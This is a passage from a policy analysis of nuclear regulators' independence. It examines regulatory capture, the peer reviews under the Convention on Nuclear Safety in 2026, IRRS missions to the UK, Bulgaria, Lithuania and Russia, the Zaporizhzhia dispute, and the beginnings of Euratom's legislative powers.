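Suppose a country has one nuclear utility and a regulator with full legal autonomy. The regulator issues licences itself, and no minister can instruct it. But its whole budget comes from the utility's fees, and almost everyone who understands the reactors works for the utility or for the foreign company that built them.

The fees alone do not breach the standards. INSAG-17 allows a state to recover the cost of regulation from licence holders if they cannot use the payments to weaken the regulator. A fee that is fixed by law and that the utility cannot withhold during a dispute would probably meet this condition. To stop the regulator from losing income when it closes a reactor, the government could set up a reserve fund or keep charging fees until the utility has dismantled the plant.

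Every nuclear regulator gets much of its data from the companies it regulates, because they operate the plants and run the tests. The IAEA's GSG-12 recommends that the regulator have enough expertise of its own to assess both the information applicants submit and any outside advice. It may hire consultants, but they should be free from conflicts of interest, and the regulator remains responsible for the decision. If a utility's analysis contained a serious error that nobody at the regulator could find, the utility would in effect be deciding whether its own plant was safe.

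The regulator in this example has the authority but not the competence that Requirement 4 calls for, so it is not effectively independent. A lawyer who read only the statute would conclude that it was. This can be true even if the utility has done nothing improper and would welcome better-informed questions.

This remedy is expensive for a small country, which cannot employ a second specialist for every one at the utility. It can employ a smaller core of experts who know what to ask, and get help from foreign regulators or from technical institutes that do not work for the utility. INSAG-17 includes independent scientific support and international cooperation among the protections for a regulator's decisions. A reviewer could test the core experts by giving them an old safety analysis with a known flaw. If they could neither find the flaw nor tell an outside expert where to look, the country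 would need more expertise before it licensed another plant.

### Can a captured regulator pass?

A sceptic could object that most of these criteria concern formal independence, which reviewers can check in a statute or a budget, while capture often develops through habit. Inspectors who have spent years with the same engineers may come to share their view of which risks are realistic. Formal independence could even make matters worse by protecting a captured regulator from a minister who wanted to reform it.

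Evidence from outside the nuclear field supports part of this objection. The OECD's *Being an independent regulator* (2016) concludes that institutional design alone does not make a regulator independent. More than half of the regulators surveyed placed no restrictions on the jobs professional staff could hold before or after their service. This is evidence of an opportunity for capture, but not of how often capture happened.

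INSAG-17, a report by the IAEA's advisers, lists threats from outside the regulator as well as weaknesses inside it, such as vague safety goals, dependence on a few decision makers, and promotions for reasons other than merit. It calls on the regulator to explain its reasons, apply its criteria consistently and keep records that let others trace a decision. A regulator that approved a weak safety case would then have to leave a written justification that critics could challenge.

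Outsiders can also notice assumptions that the regulator and the industry share. The IAEA's *Communication and Consultation with Interested Parties by the Regulatory Body* notes that public involvement allows people to challenge the regulator and the information it uses. The IAEA's *Ensuring Robust National Nuclear Safety Systems*, a later report by the same advisory group, looks for safeguards throughout the national system as well as in the regulator. Senior regulators at the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency have made a regulator's own safety culture one of four principles that should guide all its actions (NEA, 2016).

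The IAEA standards address regulatory capture, but they do not fully solve it. Most of their remedies are recommendations or advice, which a state can neglect more easily than requirements. The remedies also rely on people who may share the regulator's blind spots, since an auditor from the same profession may find the same weak argument convincing. The best evidence of independence is probably the regulator's record when safety was expensive. If it has ordered costly repairs over a company's objections and kept its budget and leaders afterwards, a reviewer has good reason to believe it is independent.

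## How states review one another under the Convention

At the Convention's review meetings, governments can ask about the record of another country's regulator. The tenth meeting took place in Vienna from 13 to 24 April 2026. The parties published no finding that any country's regulator lacked independence, and their rules make such a finding unlikely.

### From national report to country group

Preparations for the 10th Review Meeting began on 5 September 2024, when the parties agreed to split into seven country groups, each including countries with large nuclear programmes, small programmes and no plants. According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026), national reports were due on 1 September 2025. Other parties had until 15 December to send written questions, and each government had until 16 March 2026 to answer. Any party may question any other, even one in a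 different group. France's nuclear regulator, ASNR, sent questions and comments to more than 80 countries, and France received over 240 questions, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

The regulator leads its country's delegation. Under the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023), it should also invite the companies that run the plants to help write the report and to attend. The companies know their plants best, but their presence makes it awkward to discuss the regulator's independence. The delegation's official status also makes this awkward, because the foreign ministry issues its credentials under the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Rules of Procedure and Financial Rules* (2025). A regulator under pressure from its minister would have to report this in its own government's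 name. In 2026 an energy ministry official presented the British report together with the head of the Office for Nuclear Regulation, according to ONR (2026), and an executive of the utility EDF spoke for France alongside the regulator. Nothing suggests that either regulator had a complaint, but it would have been hard to raise one in this setting.

Before the session, an official called the rapporteur drafts a country review report that takes the other parties' comments into account. The rapporteur should ideally have no personal or national stake in the group's countries. At the session, the government presents its national report, answers the written questions and takes further questions from delegates. Delegates from other groups may speak if they sent substantive written questions at least four months before the meeting; otherwise they may only watch. The group then agrees on the final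 text of the country review report by consensus.

The country under review belongs to the group, so it can presumably block a finding it dislikes. Suppose the written answers showed that a minister had twice overruled the regulator on a licence. Another delegation could propose that the regulator make the final decision, but the report would include this proposal only if the minister's delegation agreed.

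### What a group can find

A country group sorts its findings under four labels. A "challenge" is a difficult issue for the country, or a weakness it needs to remedy. A "suggestion" is an area where the country needs to improve to carry out its obligations better. An "area of good performance" is a policy or programme that the country has carried out well, even if others do the same. A "good practice" must be new or revised and contribute significantly to safety. At least one country must have shown that it works, and it must not yet be common elsewhere.

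The review process has no label for a breach of the Convention. "Suggestion" comes closest, because its definition mentions the country's obligations, but a group can also suggest improvements to a country that already complies. "Challenge" is even less specific, since it covers both a defect in a regulator and an ambitious building programme that would strain a good regulator.

In the 2023 guidelines, the parties told groups to highlight "any areas of concern" in each country review report. The edition in force for the 2026 meeting, published in Chinese as the IAEA's *《核安全公约》审议过程细则* (2025), omits this instruction for country reports but keeps one for the summary of the whole meeting. The parties may have only been tidying the text, since a challenge can already include a weakness, but the remaining terms are milder.

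Sweden's review is an example of how a group uses these labels. At the previous meeting, reviewers had challenged Sweden to build up expertise at its regulator and its nuclear companies before it built new reactors. According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Sweden* (2026), the government then gave the regulator more money, and its staff grew from 315 at the end of 2023 to 394 at the end of 2025. The group closed the challenge for the regulator and set a new one, to balance the licensing of new plants against the supervision of old ones.

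Article 8 requires a regulator to have adequate resources, so a staff increase of a quarter in two years is a real result. It is less clear how much the review contributed, because IRRS missions had raised the same problem in 2012 and 2022. The Swedish government also wants new capacity equal to ten large reactors by 2045, and would have needed more people to license them anyway.

The group's conclusions on compliance were much less substantial. It found that Sweden complied with Article 5 because it had submitted a report, with Article 24 because it had attended, and with Article 20 because it had given a presentation and answered questions. It reached no conclusion on Article 8. ONR may have been referring to similar requirements to report and participate when it announced that the review had confirmed that the United Kingdom "fulfilled all requirements".

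### What the public can see

The country group sessions are confidential, and nobody may make voice recordings of them. The written questions, the answers and the country review reports go into a database that only the parties can use. Journalists may attend the opening session and the adoption of the Summary Report. Campaign groups have no right to attend, because the parties can invite only intergovernmental organisations as outside observers. According to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2023), which covers the previous meeting, the parties decided against letting delegates follow country group sessions by video link because the IAEA had identified a risk to confidentiality.

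The IAEA publishes each national report within 90 days after the meeting unless the country objects. Twelve reports were on its website at the time of the 2026 meeting, and some governments had also published theirs themselves. Others waited, including the United States, where the NRC finished *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) in August 2025 and published it in May 2026.

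Countries can choose to be more open. The report on Sweden is labelled "Restricted", but Sweden's regulator posted it on its website. Before the 2023 meeting, several governments also published the questions they had received and their answers.

The parties adopt the Summary Report by consensus. Their guidelines allow it to name countries that did not report or attend, but not to link a finding to a named country. The public can therefore learn that Mali sent no national report in 2026, but not which countries received the meeting's 57 suggestions.

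### The 2026 results

These are the parties' own counts for the last two meetings. The 2023 meeting combined two review cycles because of the pandemic, and its figures for reports and questions cover the later cycle.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 91 | 98 |
| Attended the meeting | 81 | 87 |
| Sent no national report | 8 | 13 |
| Asked no written questions | 30 | 33 |
| Written questions asked | 5,112 | 5,481 |
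| Challenges | 201 | 164 |
| Suggestions | 61 | 57 |
| Areas of good performance | 241 | 207 |
| Good practices | 15 | 22 |

In 2026, governments answered 5,246 of the 5,481 written questions on time and left only 79 unanswered. But eleven parties did not attend the meeting, and eight of those that did gave no presentation. In the Summary Report, the parties complained that a "relatively high number" of countries had only partly met their duties, which made the review less effective. The presidents of the previous two meetings had noted the same problem. In response, the parties in 2026 strongly encouraged countries to take part and asked the IAEA to keep training them.

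The absences matter less for safety than the totals suggest. None of the 13 countries that sent no report has a nuclear power plant, and Mexico is the only one of the 33 silent countries with a plant in operation. The parties' 2025 guidelines also now let a state that has no plants and plans none submit only a minimum report on its emergency preparations. Bangladesh is more worrying. It is building its first nuclear plant, and the parties listed it with Lebanon and Tunisia as the only countries that had not responded to their written questions.

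The parties also admitted that country groups had used different evaluation methods and reached different outcomes, despite new checklists meant to prevent this. The United Kingdom received five of the 22 good practices. Sweden received none, and apparently Switzerland didn't either. ENSI's *CNS Review Meeting 2026* (2026) lists four areas of good performance and one challenge for Switzerland. The United Kingdom may have had more new ideas, or its group may have been more generous. Because the groups' methods differed, the fall in challenges from 201 to 164 is poor evidence that regulators had improved.

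The parties mentioned regulators' independence only once in the Summary Report. They wrote that a regulator needs stable funding to cope with an ageing workforce and the loss of expertise, to plan ahead, and "to ensure regulatory independence". This goes a little further than Article 8, which requires adequate resources but not stable ones. A regulator facing a sudden budget cut could now point out that its own government had joined a consensus linking stable funding to independence. The meeting's president recommended that countries cover the issue in their next national reports where it applies to them. But the parties did not identify any country whose regulator had unstable funding.

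In 2023 the parties had addressed Article 8 more directly, writing that regulators should have enough qualified staff and that governments should ensure "an effective separation" between regulators and the promoters and users of nuclear energy. That passage repeated the treaty's wording without assessing whether any party had followed it, and the parties did not include it again in 2026.

France's group commended nine areas of good performance. According to ASNR, one was "the promotion of new reactors", notably through a scheme for reviewing innovative small reactors before their developers apply for a licence. This is an odd thing to praise under a treaty that requires countries to separate regulation from promotion, though the phrase may be a loose translation, and a regulator can review a design early without promoting it.

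A working group on procedure met alongside the reviews and discussed nine proposals. The parties then agreed to tidy up the wording of the guidelines and rules, survey countries on how well the review process works, and define the working group's role. They also agreed to consider discussing which types of reactor the Convention should cover, as France, Japan and Canada had suggested. This could matter for Article 8, whose separation requirement does not apply to regulators of reactors outside the Convention's definition. None of the decisions made the reviews more public or gave reviewers new powers. The next meeting is due in April 2029.

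### The dispute over Zaporizhzhia

The sharpest argument about a regulator in 2026 concerned the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces seized after the full-scale invasion of February 2022. Ukraine's regulator can no longer enter the site or supervise it directly, and Russia treats the plant as its own. Rostechnadzor, the Russian regulator, reported in *The consultations of the delegations of Russia and IAEA* (2025) that its chairman had briefed the IAEA on its supervision of the plant and on licensing there. He was part of a delegation led by the head of Rosatom, the state corporation that builds and runs Russia's reactors, although a diplomatic meeting is weak evidence of who decides on licences.

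According to the governments that objected, Russia then claimed in its national report that the plant had passed to Russian jurisdiction. In its *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026), the UK government argued that only Ukraine was entitled to report on the plant, and asked the meeting to reject Russia's reporting on it. Euratom and 26 European states (2026) condemned the claim in a joint written statement, which Ukraine, Japan, Canada and eight other countries supported. They listed ten articles of the Convention that Russia was preventing Ukraine from fulfilling. One was Article 8, because Ukraine could not ensure that its regulator operated "effectively and independently". A few weeks earlier, two groups of European regulators, ENSREG and WENRA, had accused Russia in their *Statement on the safety of the Ukraine's civil nuclear installations* (2026) of compromising the Convention's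 core principles.

The states worded their accusation about Article 8 carefully, probably because the article fits the case badly. It concerns each party's own regulator and does not plainly forbid a government from shutting another country's regulator out of a plant. The states therefore accused Russia of stopping Ukraine from doing its duty under the article. The European states also made the more direct charge that Russia had violated the Convention's general objective of a high level of safety worldwide.

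Little of this appeared in the Summary Report. The parties recorded that one country could only partly fulfil its obligations because it had lost control of an installation "as a result of armed conflict". They named neither country in that passage. In a footnote, they added that some parties had made "disagreeing statements" about the reporting on the plant, and referred readers to a separate report by the meeting's president. The meeting thus did not publicly endorse or reject Russia's claim to regulate the plant.

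Even this took "lengthy and hard-fought debates", according to ENSI, and the parties adopted the text only after Switzerland had mediated. The 2026 text was the first to mention the loss of control over a plant, but it referred only to "armed conflicts", whereas the 2023 report had named Ukraine in a heading. The European states nevertheless welcomed the mention. They could not have obtained a stronger one without Russia's consent, so they made their accusation outside the Summary Report, as 41 parties had done in the UK government's *Ukraine* (2023) after that year's meeting.

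### Attempts to strengthen the Convention after Fukushima

The parties had tried to strengthen the Convention itself after March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. They held an extraordinary meeting about the accident in August 2012. Switzerland later proposed a binding change to Article 18, which covers plant design and construction. It would have required countries to design new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that caused long-term contamination of land off the site. The same objectives would have applied to safety improvements at existing plants.

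The Convention is hard to amend. Under Article 32, the parties can adopt an amendment by consensus at a meeting or, failing that, vote by a two-thirds majority to send it to a diplomatic conference, which can adopt it with the support of two-thirds of all parties. An adopted amendment takes effect only after three-quarters of the parties have ratified it, and only for those that have. A country that disliked the Swiss text could have declined to ratify it.

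The Swiss proposal reached a conference but did not win enough support. Instead, on 9 February 2015, the parties adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, a set of principles for preventing accidents and limiting radiological harm. The Declaration keeps much of the Swiss aim for new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and reasonably practicable improvements. It did not amend the treaty, so ignoring it is not in itself a breach of the Convention. But it needed no ratification, so every party could start reporting on it at once.

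In 2023 all but one of the countries with operating nuclear plants covered the Declaration's principles in their national reports, and the exception explained in its presentation how it met them. The reviewers' comments tend to be cautious, however. The group reviewing Sweden observed only that the Swedish report "addresses compliance" with the Declaration, without saying whether Sweden complies.

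Neither the Swiss amendment nor the Declaration dealt with who controls the regulator. When the parties reaffirmed the Declaration's principles at their seventh review meeting in 2017, they asked for a special focus on Article 18. They gave Articles 6 (existing plants), 14 (safety assessment), 17 (siting) and 19 (operation) as further examples, but not Article 8. The most prominent attempt to tighten the Convention therefore left Article 8's separation duty as written in 1994.

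### Consensus and candour

Critics can fairly object that the parties cannot name a breach through a review like this. The parties do name countries that fail to send a report, but nobody can dispute that fact. A finding that a minister controls the regulator requires a judgement, and the minister's government helps decide whether it appears. In 2026, for example, the parties could not agree on a public statement about which country's regulator was responsible for Zaporizhzhia.

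The usual defence of private discussions is that officials speak more openly in them. A regulator that tells its peers it is short of engineers may get useful advice. If the same admission appeared in a newspaper, the regulator might lose the public's trust, and it would write a blander report next time. Some answers also involve security or commercial secrets. In 2026 the parties described their discussions as generally "lively and frank", but nobody who was outside the room can check that.

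This defence supports closed sessions much better than it supports consensus. A group could debate in private and still publish a conclusion that the country under review rejected, with the country's reply printed next to it. In the 2023 guidelines, the parties even asked for country review reports to include "points of agreement and disagreement". Sweden published its report, which also suggests that some frank findings can be made public, though Sweden is an easy case because its regulator is growing and its government is willing to pay for it.

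The better argument for consensus is that it keeps governments in the process. If a majority could condemn a country, delegations might vote with their allies, and a country that expected to lose could stop reporting or leave the Convention. Other countries would then know less about its reactors. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, made a related point when he opened the 2026 meeting, asking delegates to take geopolitical disputes elsewhere and not let them undermine the technical review.

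This is probably a reasonable bargain for technical problems and staff shortages, because the regulator and its government usually both want them solved. It is a much worse one for political interference, because the delegation represents the government that is interfering. Privacy then does little to make the delegation candid, and consensus lets it veto the result. Publishing every country review report would help somewhat, since a country's press and parliament could then see what its delegation had accepted and ask why it had gone no further. The parties could make that change without amending the treaty, but only by consensus.

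## How IRRS missions examine a regulator

The visiting team of foreign regulators and IAEA staff writes its own report on an IRRS mission. The host government has no vote on the findings, so a minister cannot block a criticism, although he could in a country group at the review meetings. The host still influences most stages of the process, starting with the decision to invite the team.

### From the request to the exit meeting

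After hosting a full mission, a government can invite a follow-up to check what the country has done about the findings. Both missions follow roughly the same steps, which the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024) sets out in order.

The British government hosted a full mission in October 2019 and asked for the follow-up in May 2021. The reviewers came in January 2024, slightly later than the two to four years after the full mission that the IAEA encourages. The host has complete control over this step, so a government that expects an embarrassing report can delay the follow-up, and the IAEA can only encourage it to hurry.

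In July 2023 the leaders of the review team met British officials in London for two days. The two sides agreed on the scope of the review and discussed who should be on the team, which gives a host some influence over both. The scope matters more, because reviewers can hardly criticise an arrangement they have agreed not to examine. The British scope was broad, covering everything from power plants to radiation in hospitals, as well as the optional subject of nuclear security.

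The government then assessed its own progress and sent the results to the IAEA in November, with supporting documents. The reviewers therefore start from the host's account of its own weaknesses. A host could steer them away from a problem by being selective, although they can ask for more evidence, and in this case they did. Candor can also help the officials who write the assessment. Two of the 2019 findings concerned problems that the British authorities had already listed in their action plan, and the reviewers' support presumably made it easier to get them fixed.

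The team had seven senior regulators, from Canada, France, Hungary, the United States, Sweden, Finland and the Czech Republic, plus three IAEA staff and an observer. They had seven days to cover fifteen government departments and regulators. They met the day before the official opening to compare their first impressions of the documents. The host's liaison officer attended that meeting, as the IRRS guidelines allow, to explain the practical arrangements. He worked for the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which runs energy policy. His presence probably did no harm in the British case. But if the reviewers had suspected that the energy department was pressuring the nuclear regulator, one of the department's own officials might have learned of their suspicion before the interviews began.

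For the next week the reviewers interviewed managers and staff and checked their answers against the documents. Full missions also include site visits, where reviewers can see how inspectors and plant managers deal with one another but learn much less about what ministers say to the head of the regulator. The team leader presented the results at the exit meeting on 29 January, and the IAEA issued a press release.

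### How reviewers write a finding

For each finding, the reviewers state what they observed, quote the numbered IAEA requirement it relates to, and then write a recommendation or a suggestion. The wording distinguishes the two, as in the British report, where the reviewers wrote that the government "should" do what they recommended and "should consider" doing what they suggested.

The follow-up report covers the regulator's establishment and independence in one sentence, which records that the 2019 mission made no findings on that subject. The follow-up team added none, although it made six new findings on other subjects. The report therefore does not show what evidence persuaded the reviewers that British regulators were independent.

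The finding on resources is easier to trace. In 2019 the reviewers recommended that the government publish its safety policy as a single document. The government did so in April 2021, and the reviewers closed the recommendation. In that document, the government also claimed that British law "ensures all its regulators have sufficient financial and human resources". But during the 2024 visit the reviewers learned that some regulators had cut back their oversight because they could not fill vacancies. They also heard that the government had given regulators extra duties without extra money.

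The team observed that some regulators had too few staff to do their work, and that the policy document did not explain how the government meant to provide more. It based this on two parts of GSR Part 1, the IAEA's requirements for regulatory systems. Under Requirement 1, a national safety policy must take account of the need for people and money. Under Requirement 3, the government must give the regulator the resources to fulfil its legal duties. The team recommended that the British government and the devolved administrations ensure that all the regulators have adequate resources, and that the policy elaborate on that commitment.

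Under this format, reviewers cannot criticise an arrangement merely because their own country does it differently, and the host cannot easily dismiss a finding as a foreigner's opinion. The format works best when the evidence is easy to count, as with vacancies. To criticise political pressure, a reviewer would need an observation to pair with Requirement 4, which covers independence. People who know of such pressure might hesitate to describe it to a team whose visit their own ministry had arranged. An absence of findings on independence can therefore mean either that the regulator is independent or that nobody was willing to describe the pressure.

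Findings about independence can also appear under other headings. In November 2024 an IAEA team of 16 experts reviewed Bulgaria and concluded that its nuclear regulator worked without outside influence. It also told the government that the regulator's pay budget was too small to attract and keep specialists, just as Bulgaria was planning to expand its nuclear programme. Because the IAEA standards make competence and resources conditions of effective independence, the second finding qualifies the first. Reviewers seem to reserve the word "independence" for freedom from interference and to report shortages separately, perhaps because the regulator is glad to have a staff shortage documented and the government can admit it without disgrace.

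### Comments, publication and press releases

The team leaves with preliminary findings, and the final report takes about three months. The host probably sees a draft in between, as it does in the IAEA's reviews of individual power plants, such as Novovoronezh in Russia (IAEA, 2025). In those reviews, the host makes factual comments on the draft, and the IAEA considers them before it completes the report.

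Reviewers who have spent a week in a country will make some mistakes, and a right to correct facts lets the government fix them. It can also weaken the report's recommendations, because each one depends on the observation above it. Suppose a draft stated that a minister had reversed two licensing decisions, and the government replied that he had only asked the regulator to think again. If the IAEA accepted the correction, the recommendation would lose much of its basis, and readers of the final report would not know that it had been stronger.

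Publication also appears to be the host's choice. At the end of Russia's 2013 mission, the Russian regulator told the reviewers that it would make the report public, a promise it would not have needed to make if publication were automatic. Many regulators publish promptly. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026) shows that Japan received its report three months after the mission ended and posted it within a week.

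Lithuania, which hosted a mission from 18 to 29 May 2026, was even quicker. Its press release is typical. According to *IAEA Mission Says Lithuania Committed to Continuous Improvement* (2026), from Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI, the reviewers found the country committed to improving its "robust and long-standing" regulatory activities. In July, VATESI announced the full results in *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026). The team had made five recommendations and eight suggestions but had found no "significant non-conformities". Reviewers write a recommendation only where a country does not fully meet a requirement, so there must have been several smaller non-conformities. The announcement is accurate, but someone who read only the press release would not have learned of any non-conformities.

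### What countries do with the findings

By January 2024 the United Kingdom had closed 19 of its 24 recommendations and 10 of its 19 suggestions. These totals are a poor basis for ranking countries, because one recommendation may require a new law and another only a new form. The IAEA warns against comparing such numbers between countries at the front of the British report.

Even within one country, "closed" can mean several things. In a single recommendation, the 2019 team had asked Britain to amend regulations so that a future underground waste repository would need a licence from the nuclear regulator, and to amend an act to cover the release of licensed sites with restrictions on their future use. By 2024 Parliament had changed the act, but the government expected to need another two or three years for the regulations. The IAEA team closed the recommendation and wrote a new one for the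 unfinished part. The old recommendation therefore counts among the 19 successes, although the regulations had not yet been amended.

The reviewers also accepted a partial refusal of one suggestion. In 2019 they had noted that the Environment Agency and the Care Quality Commission, which both regulate English hospitals that use radiation, had no written agreement on working together. The two bodies considered one and decided they did not need it. The follow-up team closed the suggestion because the government had set up two coordination groups that met regularly. That was probably sensible, since the aim was better coordination and an agreement was only one way to get it. But the reviewers recorded that the groups existed and met, which is easier to verify than whether coordination had improved.

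A regulator cannot raise its own budget or rewrite the law that governs it, so improving its independence depends largely on governments acting on the findings addressed to them. Nobody seems to have published a count across missions of how often reviewers criticise a regulator's independence or how often governments respond, but individual reports give some idea. The first three findings in the British report were addressed to the government, which published a policy document, created the coordination groups and changed an act of Parliament. These steps took work, but none required a minister to give up control over a regulator or find much money. The new recommendation on resources would be a harder test of the government's willingness to act.

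In Bulgaria, five of the fifteen recommendations were for the government, including the one on the regulator's budget. Bulgaria's regulator reports that the country carried out every recommendation from the IAEA's previous mission, in 2013. That is encouraging, although a regulator has reasons to present its government's record favourably. In Lithuania, VATESI and the country's radiation protection centre draw up the plan for responding to the findings and submit it to the government. This means that people who understand the findings write the plan, but also that a regulator has to ask ministers for whatever the reviewers said they should provide.

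### The IAEA reviews itself

In autumn 2024, at the IAEA's request, an IRRS mission examined the agency's own internal regulator, a staff member who oversees its use of radiation at laboratories in Austria and Monaco. It was the first IRRS mission to an international organisation. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time* (2024), the ten experts found the regulatory programme well established. They advised the IAEA to review whether the regulator had enough staff and money, and to consider formalising the arrangements that ensure its continued independence.

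A person who regulates her own employer is in a weak position even if the employer behaves well. The reviewers' advice implies that the IAEA's managers had respected the regulator's independence, but that too little was in writing to protect it from less scrupulous successors. The IAEA's advisers had made the same argument to governments two decades earlier, when they wanted regulators' powers set out in law. The phrase "consider formalising" suggests that the reviewers' advice was one of their milder findings. Two members of the review team were IAEA staff, so they were reviewing their own organisation.

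A few laboratories pose much less risk than a power plant, so the case is weak evidence of how the IAEA would treat a serious conflict of interest. But it shows that reviewers will raise independence when the problem is visible on the organisation chart and the host has asked for criticism. Both conditions were less clearly present in Russia.

### Russia in 2013 and 2026

Russia hosted a full mission in 2009 and a follow-up in November 2013. The reviewers were unusually direct about independence. Ramzi Jammal, the Canadian regulator who led the team (and also led the British follow-up ten years later), said that Rostechnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator, had become "an effective independent regulator". The IAEA (2013) reported that Rostechnadzor's authority and independence had increased. For example, Russia had lifted limits on how often and how long its inspectors could visit a plant. The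 IAEA also reported that the regulator had difficulty recruiting and keeping competent staff because the companies running the plants paid better.

The example supports the claim about authority better than the one about independence. Inspectors who can visit whenever they like are more powerful, but they may still be unable to close a reactor against the wishes of the Kremlin or of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. The IAEA's announcement didn't address how either of them influenced Rostechnadzor.

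The next mission ran from 25 October to 6 November 2026, seventeen years after the first full one. Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Novak, a former energy minister, took part in the opening meeting. He spoke about Russia's new reactors, nuclear icebreakers and plants abroad, and told the reviewers that regulation had to keep pace with science and engineering while giving safety absolute priority. A deputy prime minister's presence signals that the government takes the review seriously, but it also reminds the regulator's staff that senior officials are interested in the result.

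The IAEA team that reviewed Rostechnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator, in 2026 had 26 experts from 17 countries and was led by Faizan Mansoor of Pakistan. The much smaller 2013 team had included reviewers from Ukraine, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Finland. None of these countries took part in 2026, and Bulgaria was the only country represented on both teams. At least seven of the 17 countries (Armenia, Bulgaria, China, Egypt, Hungary, India and Turkey) operate Russian-designed reactors or are building them. Their regulators have an interest in Rostechnadzor being competent, because they rely on some of its knowledge of the designs, but they also have reasons to avoid a quarrel with the supplier. The 2026 team was friendlier to Russia than the 2013 team, although it also included experts from Japan, South Korea and Switzerland, which are not Russia's clients.

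On the last day, Karine Herviou, the IAEA's deputy director general for nuclear safety, spoke to a press conference by video link. Russian state media quoted her as calling Rostechnadzor a "strong and competent regulator". They also reported her as saying that the mission had found Russia to meet the agency's safety standards at a sufficiently high level. Neither reported remark contains the word "independent", which the team leader had used in 2013, but news agencies quote selectively and she may have addressed independence elsewhere in her remarks. If Russia publishes the final report, it should show what the mission concluded about independence. On the usual timetable, the report would be ready around February 2027.

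It is also unclear whether the reviewers looked at Rostechnadzor's work at Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian plant that Russia occupies. In a statement circulated by the IAEA in 2025, Russia called the plant a "Russian nuclear facility" under Rostechnadzor's constant supervision. The Russian announcement of the mission mentions eleven subjects and five visits to operating facilities, but does not name the facilities or refer to Zaporizhzhia. At a meeting in November 2025, Rostechnadzor's chairman reported on the plant in the main session and separately discussed preparations for the mission with Herviou.

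If the IAEA's reviewers had treated Zaporizhzhia as one of Rostechnadzor's plants, they would have lent support to Russia's claim to regulate it, but leaving it out would have meant passing over what may be the best available test of the regulator's independence. Rostechnadzor has licensed three of the plant's six reactors, in a war zone, at a time when the Russian government badly wanted those licences. A reviewer would want to know whether anyone at the regulator had raised doubts and, if so, what happened.

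The IAEA soon made its own position harder. On 16 November, ten days after the mission ended, its director general, Rafael Grossi, proposed Alexey Ferapontov as head of the agency's Department of Nuclear Energy, according to *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry* (Digges, 2026). Ferapontov has been deputy head of Rostechnadzor since 2008 and was its acting chairman during the 2013 mission. By the time of the appointment, his duties included nuclear and radiation safety, which the reviewers had just examined. Ukraine had sanctioned him in 2023 over Rostechnadzor's role at Zaporizhzhia.

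Ukraine's foreign and energy ministries demanded that Grossi reverse the appointment, arguing that it violated the IAEA Statute's rules on the integrity and independence of staff (Interfax-Ukraine, *MFA, Energy Ministry express outrage over appointment of Russian official*). Greenpeace suggested that Grossi made the appointment because he was running for UN secretary-general and needed Russia's support. Grossi rejected the criticism, saying that he was appointing a person, not "rewarding a country", and pointed out that another Russian had held the post before (Kyiv Independent, *'Normal staffing issue'*).

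There is no evidence that the appointment affected the mission. Visiting regulators conducted the review, and Ferapontov will join a different department from the one that runs IRRS missions. But the IAEA must now complete a report on a regulator while one of that regulator's leaders prepares to join the agency's senior management. If the report is favourable, critics will have an easy reason to discount it, even if the reviewers were fair.

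### Are fellow regulators too lenient?

A country that reviews another may later be reviewed by it. In July 2025 Rostechnadzor sent one of its department heads to take part in the IRRS mission to China, together with a specialist from a Russian technical centre. The following year China was among the countries that reviewed Russia. Reviewers in this position could easily be lenient with one another without explicitly agreeing to it. The usual defence of peer review is that few people outside the profession can judge a safety assessment or an inspection programme, and most of those who can are employed by the industry.

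Visiting regulators may be reluctant to tell a colleague that her inspectors are poor. They have much less reason to protect her minister, and they probably sympathise with complaints about budgets or interference. Their criticism of a government may therefore be slightly exaggerated, but their praise for another regulator is more suspect. This suggests that peer review is better suited to checking a regulator's independence than its competence, as long as the reviewers can get the evidence and their own governments don't mind them causing offence. The second condition is doubtful for some of the countries that reviewed Russia.

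IRRS missions depend on invitations, and the governments that interfere most with their regulators have the least reason to invite a team, unless they are confident of the result. The missions are therefore poor evidence of how common interference is worldwide, and better reviewers would not solve this problem. However, a host that has asked for a review is more likely to open its files, and an inspector who arrived against a government's will might learn less. Governments can also commit in advance to periodic reviews, as members of the European Union have done under EU law.

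Diplomatic wording is probably the most tolerable weakness of an IRRS report, at least when the host publishes the report in full. Bulgaria's regulator released its results to reporters in March 2025, and one newspaper's headline was that the government gave the regulator too little money to attract and keep experts. The finding was clear despite the polite general conclusions because it specified who should act and what was missing. An entry of "no findings" on independence gives journalists no such detail. Reviewers could fix that fairly easily by listing the licensing decisions, budget requests and dismissals they examined.

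## European Union law: independence and peer review as enforceable duties

The Convention requires states to keep their nuclear regulators separate, but no court can enforce that duty. EU members have accepted similar duties under EU law, which the Court of Justice in Luxembourg can enforce. They did so through Euratom, a treaty organisation founded in 1957 that has the same members and institutions as the EU.

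### How Euratom gained the power to legislate

Euratom's founding treaty has no chapter on nuclear plant safety. It allows the Council of the European Union, which represents the national governments, to set "basic standards" that protect workers and the public from radiation. When Euratom joined the Convention, a legal dispute arose over whether this power extended to reactors.

A regional organisation that joins the Convention must declare which of the Convention's subjects fall within its powers. In December 1998 the Council approved a declaration that claimed only radiation doses and public information for emergencies. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 16 November 1999* (1999) completed the accession on those terms, but the Commission had already sued the Council for claiming too little. Both sides agreed that Euratom could not license plants. The Council argued that national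 governments had therefore kept the power to regulate them, and the Commission replied that the risks from a running plant were still a matter of public health.

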